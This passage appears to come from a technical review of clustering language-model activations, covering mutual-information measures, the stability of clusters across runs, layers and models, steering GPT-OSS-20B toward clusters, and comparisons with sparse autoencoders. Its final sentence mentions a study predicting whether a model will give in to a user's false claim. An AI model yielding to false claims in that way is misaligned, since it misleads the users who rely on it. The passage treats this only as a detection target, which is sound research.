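One can test what a cluster reflects by computing the mutual information, defined earlier, between cluster membership and each of the input token, the position and the next token. In the worked example with a = 3, cluster membership gives 1 bit of information about the input token and none about the prediction. With a = 1 and b = 3, the two values are swapped.

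In real text, the two are related. A group that contains all occurrences of "New" also predicts "York" quite well, even if the vectors represent only the current word. The relevant quantity is therefore

I(group; next token | input token)

which is the information that membership adds once the input token is known. Swapping the two tokens gives the corresponding measure for the input. Position needs the same treatment, since some of BERT's late clusters consist of sentence-initial words.

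These measures are too high when each word occurs only a few times. Suppose someone assigns 20 occurrences of each of 1,000 words to 400 groups at random. Each word then appears in almost 20 different groups, so knowing the word seems to narrow the 400 groups to about 20. The calculated mutual information is about 4.4 bits, although the true value is zero. The correction is to shuffle the group labels, repeat the calculation, and subtract the result from the original value.

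#### Agreement between runs, layers and models

K-means starts from random centres, so arbitrary groups often change between runs. Abrahao's ten categories had an average agreement of 0.76 between runs on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Stability is necessary but does not prove that separate groups exist, because k-means also cuts an elongated cloud without gaps at nearly the same place every time.

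A measure of agreement between two groupings of tokens needs a correction for chance, because both groupings usually put most pairs of tokens in different groups. If two unrelated groupings each have 100 groups of equal size, they agree on about 98% of all pairs. Specht and colleagues use a version of the Rand index without this correction. Their scores can still be used to rank layers, and the best match for almost every layer was an immediate neighbour. The skip connection makes this likely regardless of what the clusters represent, so agreement between distant layers would be more informative.

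Their matching procedure is less reliable for individual clusters. It calculates a cost for each pair of clusters and accepts a match if the cost is at most 0.0025. Their formula gives two clusters with no token in common a cost of only about 0.001 if each contains 0.05% of the tokens, the smallest size they allow. At layer 15 of two models trained from Llama, one of the best matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". Specht and colleagues take the weaker matches at this layer as a sign that later training changed its concepts, but this pairing may instead result from the small size of some clusters.

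Some agreement extends across models. Specht and colleagues found similar clusters in Qwen models of different sizes, but much weaker agreement between Qwen and Llama. Abrahao tested a relation rather than the clusters themselves, and found that the average vectors for different next tokens lie further apart in categories where the choice of token depends more on context. With parts of speech as categories, this dependence, measured as information in one model, predicted the spread of the vectors in another for all twelve pairings of the four models, with a median rank correlation of 0.76. The models differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens, so a peculiarity of one model cannot explain this result.

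#### Changing the model's vectors

A cluster can pass all these checks and still have no effect on what the model does next, and only an intervention can reveal this. In the worked example with a = 3, the groups for "bank" and "lender" are clear and stable, but if the remaining layers use only the second coordinate, moving a vector from one group to the other doesn't change the output.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed GPT-OSS-20B's middle-layer vectors in small steps so that the summary moved towards a chosen cluster centre. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the unmodified model added them one at a time. When they pushed it towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval", the model used the formula n(n + 1)/2. On 33 new prompts, they pushed the model towards a cluster about resolving ambiguities, and the expected behaviour appeared in 30.

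They compared this with sparse autoencoders, a widely used alternative that represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Steering with these features produced the behaviour in 20 of the 33 prompts, even after a more thorough search for good settings. Steering with the clusters of summaries therefore worked better for this behaviour.

When summing the numbers from 1 to 61, the model used the formula without steering, and no push made it add them one at a time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that steering can only choose among approaches that are already plausible for the prompt. A successful push is also better evidence that its direction matters than that the cluster's boundary does, since a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Random pushes of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the cluster.

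### The case for clustering

Clustering can reveal distinctions that no researcher thought to look for, which probes cannot do. Clusters of BERT's token vectors separated percentages from sums of money, a distinction that no standard list of word classes would have made. Another cluster grouped "housekeeping", from a headline about welfare staff, with "Granny" and "Nanny", although the headline did not mention anyone's gender. Such a cluster is a reason to test for bias. If the same words are already together at the embedding layer, the association comes from BERT's word vectors rather than its processing of the sentence.

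Of the clusters described here, those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu have the strongest support. They centred their summaries before clustering, named the clusters on one set of texts and examined them on another, and compared them with clusters of raw vectors. Interventions changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. They also asked language models to describe how each of 100 solutions proceeded, given only the sequence of cluster names. Other models rated how well these descriptions matched ones based on the full text, averaging 5.74 out of 10. The best alternative, a sparse autoencoder designed to change slowly from token to token, scored 4.86.

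This success depends on first learning a summary that suppresses the current word, whose influence is the main obstacle to clustering raw vectors. A summary that works well for one purpose may also work poorly for another. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict early in an answer whether a model would give in to a user's false claim, the unsupervised summaries did better than chance, but summaries trained on examples of this behaviour did better still.
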